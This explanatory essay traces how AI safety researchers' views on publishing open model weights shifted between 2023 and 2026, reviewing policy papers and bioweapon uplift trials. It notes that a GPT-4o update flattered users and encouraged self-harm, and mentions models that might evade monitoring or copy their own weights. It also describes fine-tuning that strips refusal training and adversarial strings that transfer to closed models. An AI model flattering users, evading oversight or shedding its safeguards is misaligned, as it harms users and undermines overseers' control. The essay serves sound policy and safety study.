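# Why the AI safety community softened on open-weight models

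## What was the case against releasing model weights in 2023?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through an app or a programming interface, where the developer can watch for abuse and withdraw access. Since 2023 people have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models.

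In 2023 many people in the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and writers motivated mainly by the prospect of catastrophe from AI, argued that developers should withhold the weights of highly capable models, either voluntarily or because the law required it. By 2025 and 2026 many of them held mixed positions or did not campaign on the question. Their 2023 argument had several parts, and a person could give up one while keeping the rest.

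### What a downloader can do

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights determine what the model produces from a given input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and anyone with a copy of the weights file has what that money produced.

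Running the file is cheap. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the computing to train the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, and that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a powerful model than to build one, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. (Writers in 2023 usually said "open-source", although most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code.)

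A downloader can run the model privately, with no company keeping logs. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate software, so a downloader can leave them out. Seger and colleagues noted that removing the filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion required deleting one line of code. Access to the weights also helps people attack other models. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

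The most important of these powers is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on many examples of refusals. Further training on examples of compliance undoes this, as Jeff Kaufman explained in *Public Weights?* (2023), a personal blog post. It takes little computing because the knowledge is already in the model and only the refusals need to be removed. Adding a new dangerous ability is harder because it requires suitable data, more computing and some skill.

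Later work has mostly supported this. Developers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second update, cited research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the protection. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to ordinary tasks, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, concluded that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make removing them laborious. They saw more promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, though results have been mixed.

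*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that many companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and that researchers used fine-tuning to strip safeguards from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from Llama 2. It concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the deeper weakness. This is partly right, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training data and close the account afterwards, while a publisher of open weights can't do either.

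### Why nobody can take a release back

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

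Corrections have the same problem. Ordinary software updates usually give users something they want, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so the people who valued that ability have good reason to keep the old version.

The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model made this vivid in 2023. Meta announced the model in February and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, people had posted them on several public websites, in breach of the terms.

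### Uplift and marginal risk

Two measures recur throughout the dispute. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the internet or other existing tools. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose.

An invented example shows how uplift and marginal risk differ. Suppose 200 people without specialist training attempt a difficult and harmful task, and 4 succeed with a search engine alone, while 10 succeed with a newly published model. The uplift is 6 successes per 200 attempts, or three percentage points. Now suppose people could already download an older model, with which 8 in 200 succeed. The new release adds only 2 successes, and its marginal risk is those 2 weighted by the damage each would do. Without the older model, all 6 would have counted. So the marginal risk of a release shrinks as comparable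 models spread, while its uplift stays the same, though small additions can still add up over many releases.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show how much risk open models add, assess how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. The paper appeared after the main arguments for restraint, and much of the debate since has been about whether those arguments could meet its requirements.

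### The argument for restraint

Seger and colleagues made the fullest statement of the case in a September 2023 paper. Its 22 authors came from universities, policy institutes and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In July, Anderljung and colleagues had argued that developers should hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that deployment was safe, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the vendor has a patch. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and non-profits, also advised against open release of the most capable models, according to an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

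In short, the argument was that models would soon give dangerous help, that safeguards on open weights do not hold, and that release is permanent, so developers should withhold the most capable models. This conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that withholding a model keeps its abilities from the wrong people and that the harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost. Seger and colleagues addressed both, and the table includes them.

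| Premise | Which models it concerned | Its support in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: models will give people serious help in causing mass harm | Future | A forecast, with early signs from company testing |
| Safeguards: users can strip the protections from open weights | Current, extended to future ones | Direct demonstrations |
| Permanence: nobody can recall published weights | Current and future | The nature of digital copying, and the LLaMA leak |
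| Denial: withholding weights keeps the ability from people who would misuse it, at least for a time | Future | An assumption about what other developers would do |
| Balance: the harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost | Future | A judgement, with alternatives to soften the loss |

The case depended most on the capability premise, which had the least evidence behind it. Seger and colleagues were chiefly concerned about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also mentioned models that might evade monitoring or copy their own weights elsewhere, but called this more speculative, so the case against open weights was mainly about misuse by people. They accepted that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, and Anderljung and colleagues said much the same. For future models, Seger and colleagues relied partly on Anthropic, which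 had tested its own models with biosecurity experts and thought the effect on misuse was probably small at the time but could become real within two to three years.

Seger and colleagues called it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, but they said in a footnote that they were not predicting how risky that generation would be. These statements are consistent only if the premise is a precaution, meaning that developers should prepare because the danger might come soon, though nobody can say when. Evidence that a 2023 model was harmless doesn't refute that premise, but the premise should become somewhat less convincing with each more capable generation that passes without the expected harm.

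Critics disputed the case against release from the start. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought the near-term dangers of closed systems were considerably higher than "any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open ones. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six. They wrote that Seger and colleagues, in discussing cyberattacks, had offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident and had not compared open models with what an attacker could get from the internet or from a closed model with its safeguards bypassed.

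The criticism is accurate, and it weakens any claim about the models of 2023. It does less to weaken Seger and colleagues' argument, which was about models that did not yet exist. CSET's explainer made the same distinction, noting that a person can favour opening current models and oppose opening later ones.

The premise that safeguards could be removed was much better supported. Kaufman, who worked at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, thought an experiment there by Gopal and colleagues had shown pretty well that people could strip Llama 2's protections, regardless of what it showed about how dangerous the underlying model was. The claim that people could do the same to future models was an inference from the lack of any reliable way to prevent it.

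Defenders of openness answered the safeguards and permanence premises with an argument from ordinary software. Publishing code lets attackers look for flaws, but it also lets many more people find and fix them, and on the whole this has helped defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, doubted that the same would hold for AI models. Software flaws are often easy for attackers to find anyway, and a small patch usually closes them and reaches users automatically. Researchers may not know what inside an AI model causes a fault, the repair is seldom complete, and users may never install it. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and expected the balance between attack and defence to vary from model to model.

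The premise that withholding weights would deny others the same capabilities got less attention at the time than it deserved. Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, even when the original model stayed closed. Seger and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but that by September 2022 a developer could in theory get an equally powerful model for $450,000. On these figures, withholding weights could only delay the spread of capabilities. A delay was roughly what they wanted, since they proposed withholding the riskiest models "at least initially", until society had better defences. But even a delay depends on other capable developers withholding their weights too.

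### What the advocates of restraint conceded

Seger and colleagues wrote that openness had brought substantial net benefits to date. For each of three benefits, they asked whether measures short of publishing the weights could provide it.

One benefit of releasing weights was outside scrutiny, since more people looking at a model find more faults, including those that show up only after fine-tuning. Opponents of release proposed substitutes: audits, professional testing teams, rewards to the public for reporting failures, and staged release, in which a developer offers successively larger versions through a service and monitors how people use them. These could replace open scrutiny only partially at best. An early reward scheme at OpenAI drew more than 1,500 submissions but found few problems that the company's own testers had missed.

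Another argument for release was faster progress, in safety research as well as in products. Measuring what a model can do often requires only sending it questions. Alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, typically requires fine-tuning, and interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, requires full or nearly full access to the weights and activations. They thought interpretability methods were still too immature to run on the largest models, so publishing those models would help the field little for the time being. For the other research, they recommended structured access, which gives vetted researchers deep access to a model without publishing its weights. They acknowledged that a company that decides who gets access, and how much, also shapes what outsiders can study.

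The last claimed benefit of open release was that it would spread power away from a few companies. Seger and colleagues granted that open models let many more people adapt AI and profit from it, but doubted that this would reduce the leading companies' control of frontier development, where computing, data and talent were concentrated. They preferred to address that control through public deliberation and regulation.

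Their recommendations were also conditional. Before publishing a highly capable model, a developer should assess its risks, including what others could turn it into by fine-tuning. Industry and open-source groups should agree on standards for which components to release and when. Where the stakes were high enough, governments should be ready to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines. The recommendations came with a warning that companies might use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors.

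Some who accepted the argument disliked its conclusion. Kaufman wrote that a world in which people could access language models only through a few tightly regulated organisations "feels like a massive loss of potential", and saw no way to avoid it unless someone found safeguards that users could not trivially remove.

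## Did the AI safety community change its position, and who moved?

Kaufman accepted the case for restraint with regret, and other members of the community never fully accepted it, which leaves less change to explain. If nearly everyone had opposed publishing weights in 2023 and turned neutral by 2026, we would expect many people to have described a conversion by now, but few have. Several held mixed positions from the start, a handful later described changing their minds on particular points, and others who now write on the subject had no known view in 2023. The advice people give has changed, and they seem to push less hard for restraint, but their worry about future open models has changed much less.

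A person's position on open weights has four parts, which can change separately: how dangerous they think today's downloadable models are, how dangerous they expect more capable models to be, whether they support legal limits on publishing weights, and whether they are willing to campaign for those limits. For example, someone might think current models are harmless and still want a law ready for their successors. It is also possible to expect open models to kill a great many people but never raise it with a legislator, because the campaign seems sure to fail. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, came close to this second position in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025). He expected many deaths from open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons, but advised people worried mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against these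 models.

### Mixed positions in 2023 and 2024

The community was visibly divided within weeks of Seger and colleagues' paper. LessWrong, a forum where many people in the community publish, has an index called *Open Source AI* that lists about 35 posts on the subject. Readers' votes gave the highest score to "Propaganda or Science", which a user called 1a3orn posted on 2 November 2023 to question the evidence that open models would help bioterrorists. Readers may value a post without agreeing with it, but a community united behind restraint would be unlikely to have scored this one highest.

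The next day Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed a compromise in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023). He modelled it on responsible disclosure, in which security researchers wait before publishing a flaw. Developers could publish a model's weights once any necessary protective measures were in place. Marks asked readers to imagine that open models always trailed the best proprietary model by two years, and that the proprietary model was used throughout the economy to monitor for attacks. He argued that the weaker open models would not be what killed people as long as people could trust the stronger one.

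In *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, a LessWrong thread from 2024 or earlier, participants disagreed about whether publishing weights brings powerful AI closer. Some thought it drew in investment. Others replied that it also spread safety research, which had far fewer people working on it and so might gain more. One participant disliked what seemed to be a generic "yay open-source" mood and feared it would make later releases harder to stop.

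Markus Anderljung, one of the main contributors to the 2023 case, soon added a different remedy without withdrawing the earlier one. He was lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* and a co-author of Seger and colleagues' paper. In May 2024 he co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* with Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. The paper argued that controlling which systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. It urged governments and others to work on adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent, as a complement to the existing approach.

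Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave a fuller version of the mixed view in a Twitter thread on open-source AI. LessWrong lists his copy of the thread under 31 July 2024, about three months before the US presidential election and almost six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Ngo started from a strong presumption in favour of openness, because it had driven progress in software for decades. He also thought open models had been very valuable for alignment research, especially interpretability.

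Ngo feared that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders in the long run. He expected people to discover new weapons of mass destruction as AI speeds up science, while human bodies stay about as vulnerable as they are now, even if defenders can protect infrastructure. He thought it was easy to worry too much about terrorists, and was more concerned about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. He doubted that a rogue open model copying itself across the internet would gain much power, and worried more about AI systems deployed inside influential institutions.

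Ngo's policy depended on the open-closed gap, the time by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. He wanted a gap of a year or two, which he said was roughly the current one, so that the world could assess big risks and prepare for them. If open models looked likely to catch up, he would require developers to wait before publishing weights, while others used the new model to strengthen their defences. He credited Marks with the idea but wanted a fixed waiting period, because he expected red tape and special interests to drag out an open-ended one. He thought almost everyone agreed on great caution over models able to design new weapons of mass destruction, and that the dispute was over how many procedural rules to lock in beforehand. He blamed this dispute on a breakdown of trust between safety researchers and people who wanted faster progress.

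Ngo does not describe a change of mind anywhere in the thread, and the gap between open and closed models that he relied on has since narrowed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Someone who still held Ngo's 2024 view would now have more reason to support a compulsory delay, although open models that are still months behind may not have caught up in the sense he meant.

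A September 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposed that a company or regulator name a tripwire, a specific dangerous capability such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction. Burdensome precautions, including control of the weights, would apply only to models that reached it. Seger and colleagues had also limited their advice to highly capable models, but the two proposals differ on what a developer should presume when nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be. Seger and colleagues would presume danger, whereas the tripwire proposal would exempt a model from the restrictions until tests showed a problem. Much of what looks like softening may be this change of default.

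### From whether to release to how to manage it

In 2025 and 2026, safety researchers wrote more about adapting to open models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. She recommended making good use of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it reaches models that anyone can get. Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar argument about a year earlier, and Toner was still defending the view in September 2025.

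*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, is the best evidence of the new emphasis, partly because its authors include Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart of the Center for AI Safety, four people affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, Yoshua Bengio, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models. The paper describes 16 unsolved problems, such as testing what a model can do after tampering and tracing modified copies after release. Its authors say openness allows more research and spreads power, but also warn that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

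The paper brings together people who had disagreed about restraint, on a question they could work on jointly. It does not show 22 safety researchers giving up on restraint. Seger and colleagues also numbered 22, but Elizabeth Seger is the only person on both lists. Rishi Bommasani, who had criticised the evidence for restraint as the second author of Kapoor and colleagues' paper, signed this one too. The paper also leaves governance strategies out of its scope, so a signatory could favour a legal ban on the most capable open models and still agree with all of it. Seger herself did move, but only to a limited extent. In 2023 she led the case for withholding some models, and by 2026 she was helping to make published ones safer.

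*Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed tiers of openness in which a developer earns a wider release by demonstrating safety. That keeps the burden of proof on the developer, so it is stricter than the Carnegie tripwire and fairly close to what Seger and colleagues had asked for. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and Petropoulos, two researchers at the centre, called openness and safety compatible but wrote that, without substantial progress, each new release is another "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

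### Neutrality in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 large technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. The letter, on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open models preserve competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider. More than a hundred companies signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. Some supporters suspected the AI safety community of organising the opposition, which prompted the blogger Scott Alexander, a longtime member of that community, to look for an organised opposition.

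In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that open models could not survive, but they treated this as collateral damage. Alexander called himself neutral too, preferring to save political capital for other causes, although he doubted that open weights would be sustainable in the long term.

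This is one well-connected writer's impression, and he asked readers to tell him of any exceptions. Other observers had similar impressions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in his weekly AI newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*, quoted the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thought the companies' letter opposed an agenda that mostly did not exist, since nobody was trying to ban open models. In September, Hedlin remarked that open-weight policy had attracted surprisingly little attention during a month full of AI safety news. None of the three counted organisations or compared 2026 with 2023, so their remarks are better evidence of silence in 2026 than of a change since 2023.

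Some in the AI safety community still oppose publishing dangerous models. Mowshowitz wrote in a newsletter heading that open frontier models are unsafe and nothing can fix this. He expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, within about a year. In the same issue, he backed a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, even though the bill exempts open models.

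On LessWrong, Andrew Dickson warned in March 2025 that nobody had a plan for preventing loss of control in open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) argued that open models would undermine most of the defences that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in an essay on AI risk. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but Amodei denied in a statement that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights as a category.

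Others want drastic limits on AI and regard open models as a distraction. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (November 2026) called for a halt to frontier development, arguing that AI systems that improve their successors are the biggest danger. Companies with the most computing power build such systems, and danielms judged that current open models could not start this process, so stopping it would not require banning them. The author disclosed working for a company that serves open models.

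The table sets out how five of these people and groups stood on the four parts of the question.

| Who and when | Current models | Later models | Legal limits | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues, September 2023 | Arguably no extreme risk | Possibly extreme, perhaps from the next generation | Yes, if the stakes are high enough | Published advice to developers and governments |
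| Ngo, July 2024 | Tolerable while open models trail by a year or two | Serious, because attack outruns defence | A fixed delay if open models catch up | None proposed |
| Casper and colleagues, March 2026 | Real harm, including synthetic images of child abuse | Could soon cross critical thresholds | Outside the paper's scope | A call for more research |
| Mowshowitz, summer 2026 | Less dangerous than he had expected | Unsafe, with no possible fix | Backs a shutdown bill that exempts open models | Argues in public, with some reluctance |
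| Alexander, August 2026 | Hacking and small attacks, which governments would react to | Openness probably unsustainable | Expects a ban after a first disaster, and does not seek one now | Declines |

The entries in the column on later models differ least. All five expected sufficiently capable open models to cause trouble, but they disagreed on what to do and when.

### Who says they changed their mind?

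First-person accounts would be the best guide to why people changed their positions, but there are only a few. Alexander wrote in a footnote that he and several others objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open "because we didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then run a frontier laboratory. In fact, training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and a person who downloads one can use it but can't build its successor. This is a clear reason for worrying less, but Alexander starts from 2016 and doesn't say what he thought when Seger and colleagues were writing.

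Mowshowitz conceded that the level of capability at which open models become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected". He revised only his view of when that would happen, and his conclusion stayed the same.

Stephen Casper, who led *Open Technical Problems*, described a different surprise in his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. He recalled that at the end of 2024, people discussing the most advanced systems usually meant closed models from a few companies. He first took DeepSeek's success in January 2025 for a "flash in the pan", but new open models near the frontier then kept arriving every few weeks. He now considers such releases inevitable, and he asked the safety community to do more to manage the risks. If anything, his estimate of the danger had gone up, and he pointed out that a search of Hugging Face turns up some 7,000 models that users have altered specifically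 to remove safeguards.

These accounts concern different beliefs: what someone can do with a copy of the weights, how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, and whether open releases would continue. Nobody in these accounts who urged restraint in 2023 calls that advice a mistake.

### Gaps in the evidence

Very few people made comparable statements at both the start and the end of the period. Only Seger and Anderljung, among those who wrote Seger and colleagues' paper, reappear on the later papers by Casper's and Bernardi's groups. A joint paper is also a poor guide to any one author's opinion, because people sign papers they mostly agree with.

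Newcomers also complicate the comparison. Hedlin, Özcan, Petropoulos and danielms all wrote about open models in 2025 or 2026, and none has a known position from 2023. If a field doubles in size and the new members are more relaxed about open weights, its average opinion softens without anyone changing their mind. In that case, persuasion would not explain the shift.

Silence is even harder to interpret. An organisation may say nothing because it has come to favour openness, because its staff disagree, because it has more urgent work, or because it wants to avoid criticism. Mowshowitz, discussing the pressure on Anthropic to sign the July letter, advised saying as little as possible during a pile-on. An organisation that follows that advice looks neutral whatever it believes. Seger and colleagues had also offered recommendations rather than run a campaign, so it isn't clear how much campaigning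 there was in the first place.

### What each explanation predicts

The mixed statements by Marks, Bernardi and colleagues, Ngo and the Carnegie Endowment all appeared between November 2023 and September 2024, before both the 2024 election and the release of R1, so neither event can have caused them. Those events could still explain why such positions became more common afterwards, or why organisations went quiet.

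DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, so dates alone can't separate the effect of Chinese releases from that of US politics. Comparing groups in different countries may help. A strong open model from China weakens the case for restraint in London and Brussels as much as in Washington, whereas a change of US government should matter most to groups that lobby in Washington.

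The hardest explanation to test is accommodation, in which people kept their beliefs but stopped pressing them so they could spend their effort elsewhere, because it looks much like persuasion to an outsider. The best evidence for it would be people saying in the same document that they expect harm from open-weight models and that they will not campaign against them.

| Explanation | When people should have moved | Who should have moved most | What should have changed |
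|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of harm | After null results, and back again after positive ones | People who follow the experiments closely | Estimates of present risk |
| Dependence on open models | As safety research came to rely on them | Researchers on model internals, ahead of policy staff | The value placed on openness, with risk estimates steady |
| Chinese releases | Abruptly, after January 2025 | People in every country | Belief that withholding weights keeps capabilities from anyone |
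| US political climate | After November 2024 | US policy groups | Public support for legal limits |
| Accommodation | Whenever opposition began to look too costly | Organisations with limited political influence to spend | Campaigning, with beliefs about risk unchanged |

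## Did studies finding little uplift change minds?

If weak evidence of harm softened the community, people should have relaxed after null results and worried more after positive ones. A null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, does not show that the effect is zero. Small studies often produce null results because chance differences between a few participants can hide a real effect. Most uplift trials have been small, and nearly all concern biological weapons, which were central to the 2023 argument.

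### An experiment with no comparison group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, reported on a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, pretended to be bioterrorists. They tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the organisers chose partly because most people now have some immunity to it. The organisers told them to state their murderous aims openly. Participants questioned both Meta's own version of Llama 2 and one that outside developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to ignore its safety training.

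Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version almost always tried to help. Nobody collected everything they needed within one to three hours, although one person came very close. The organisers then asked the altered model the missing questions themselves and found that it could answer them. That test is weak evidence about beginners, who would not know what to ask or which answers to ignore. The model also invented references, which wasted a good deal of participants' time. Gopal and colleagues mainly concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, however well protected, would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses.

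No group at the hackathon was limited to the internet, so the experiment could show that fine-tuning removes refusals but could not measure uplift. Kaufman raised this problem in *Public Weights?* on 1 November 2023, although the experimenters were his colleagues. He asked for a follow-up that included a group with no AI model, and guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse. A prediction market he quoted put the chance of that at 17%. He thought open models would probably make such attacks significantly easier within a few years, whatever a follow-up showed about Llama 2.

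The next day, in *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked the sources on biological risk that Seger and colleagues had cited. 1a3orn judged the best of them to be statements by Anthropic, which relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest led back to a single earlier experiment, which also had no control group.

Many people who worried about AI accepted the criticism. In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, one of Gopal's co-authors called some of it justified. One of Seger's co-authors thought the criticism was valid, both of the quality of the research they had cited and of how strongly they had made their case. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, another site popular with the community, freedomandutility (2023) agreed that policy papers had been overconfident and asked for better experiments.

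Several commenters added that they were worried about future models. One wrote that nobody serious was claiming that current systems created significant biological risk. Another replied that one of Gopal's co-authors had asserted that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The community was not entirely consistent, but many members had already granted that existing models gave little help before anyone published a controlled trial, so a null result about those models would only confirm what they thought.

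### Two null results in early 2024

RAND, a US research institute, published the first controlled study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in January 2024. Twelve teams of three researchers each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

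Plans made with an AI model scored slightly lower on average than plans made without one, 3.30 against 3.52, and no plan reached a satisfactory score. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a rough 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore evidence against a large average benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

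The models in the RAND study also kept their safeguards, which limits how far the result applies to open-weight models, because people who download a model can remove them. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to ordinary searching. Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, and it scored highest. But its biology score came mainly from diligently reading published papers, and only four specialists scored its plan, without the usual discussion. The researchers also warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

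Later that month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse requests. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks in a session of up to five hours, and the graders did not know who had used the model.

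GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. The company concluded that the non-refusing model might improve experts' access to dangerous information, but it didn't know how much a gain of that size would matter.

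People dropped some of this caution when they passed the results on. LessWrong carried a post titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (2024), and about a week later another titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. The second title was wrong, because OpenAI had found gains, though they might have been due to chance. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, thought both teams might have overstated their results. He noted that OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a biological threat, and he described a dispute over a statistical correction that changed which of its results counted as significant.

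The person who posted RAND's negative result on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they had passed on earlier claims about the danger, in the movement's monthly newsletter and in private conversations, and so thought it important to publicise this result. They were trying to correct the record, but the post doesn't mention any change of view about publishing weights.

### Anthropic's change of assessment in 2025

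Anthropic's early trials also found no clear uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published uplift studies, lists a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts that found no significant uplift and a 2025 laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons. In its trial, people using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this kind of trial was one reason Anthropic put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. They also note that earlier uplift trials had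 been extremely small, some with only eight to ten people.

Anthropic's decision was a precaution, because it had not ruled out serious help but had not demonstrated it either. METR, a research group that tests AI models, pointed out that until about then a developer could partly rule out danger by showing that its model did worse than experts on written biology tests. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities.

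Brent and McKelvey (2025) were much more worried in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published the same year. They argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their paper does not report a controlled trial, so it does not overturn the 2024 result, which in any case concerned older models. But it does show that experts were becoming more concerned in 2025.

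### Novices in the laboratory

Until then, all the larger studies had tested planning or searching for information. Biologists often argue that the real obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing experiments, which has to be tested in a laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to get bacteria to produce a protein, a common and harmless task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

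After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the internet group, but their results for each attempt add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The researchers presented the study as a test of whether such measurements are possible, and said it was too small to yield statistically significant results.

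*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that model parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals were much less of a problem than in the RAND study.

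The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that gap. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to about 12%.

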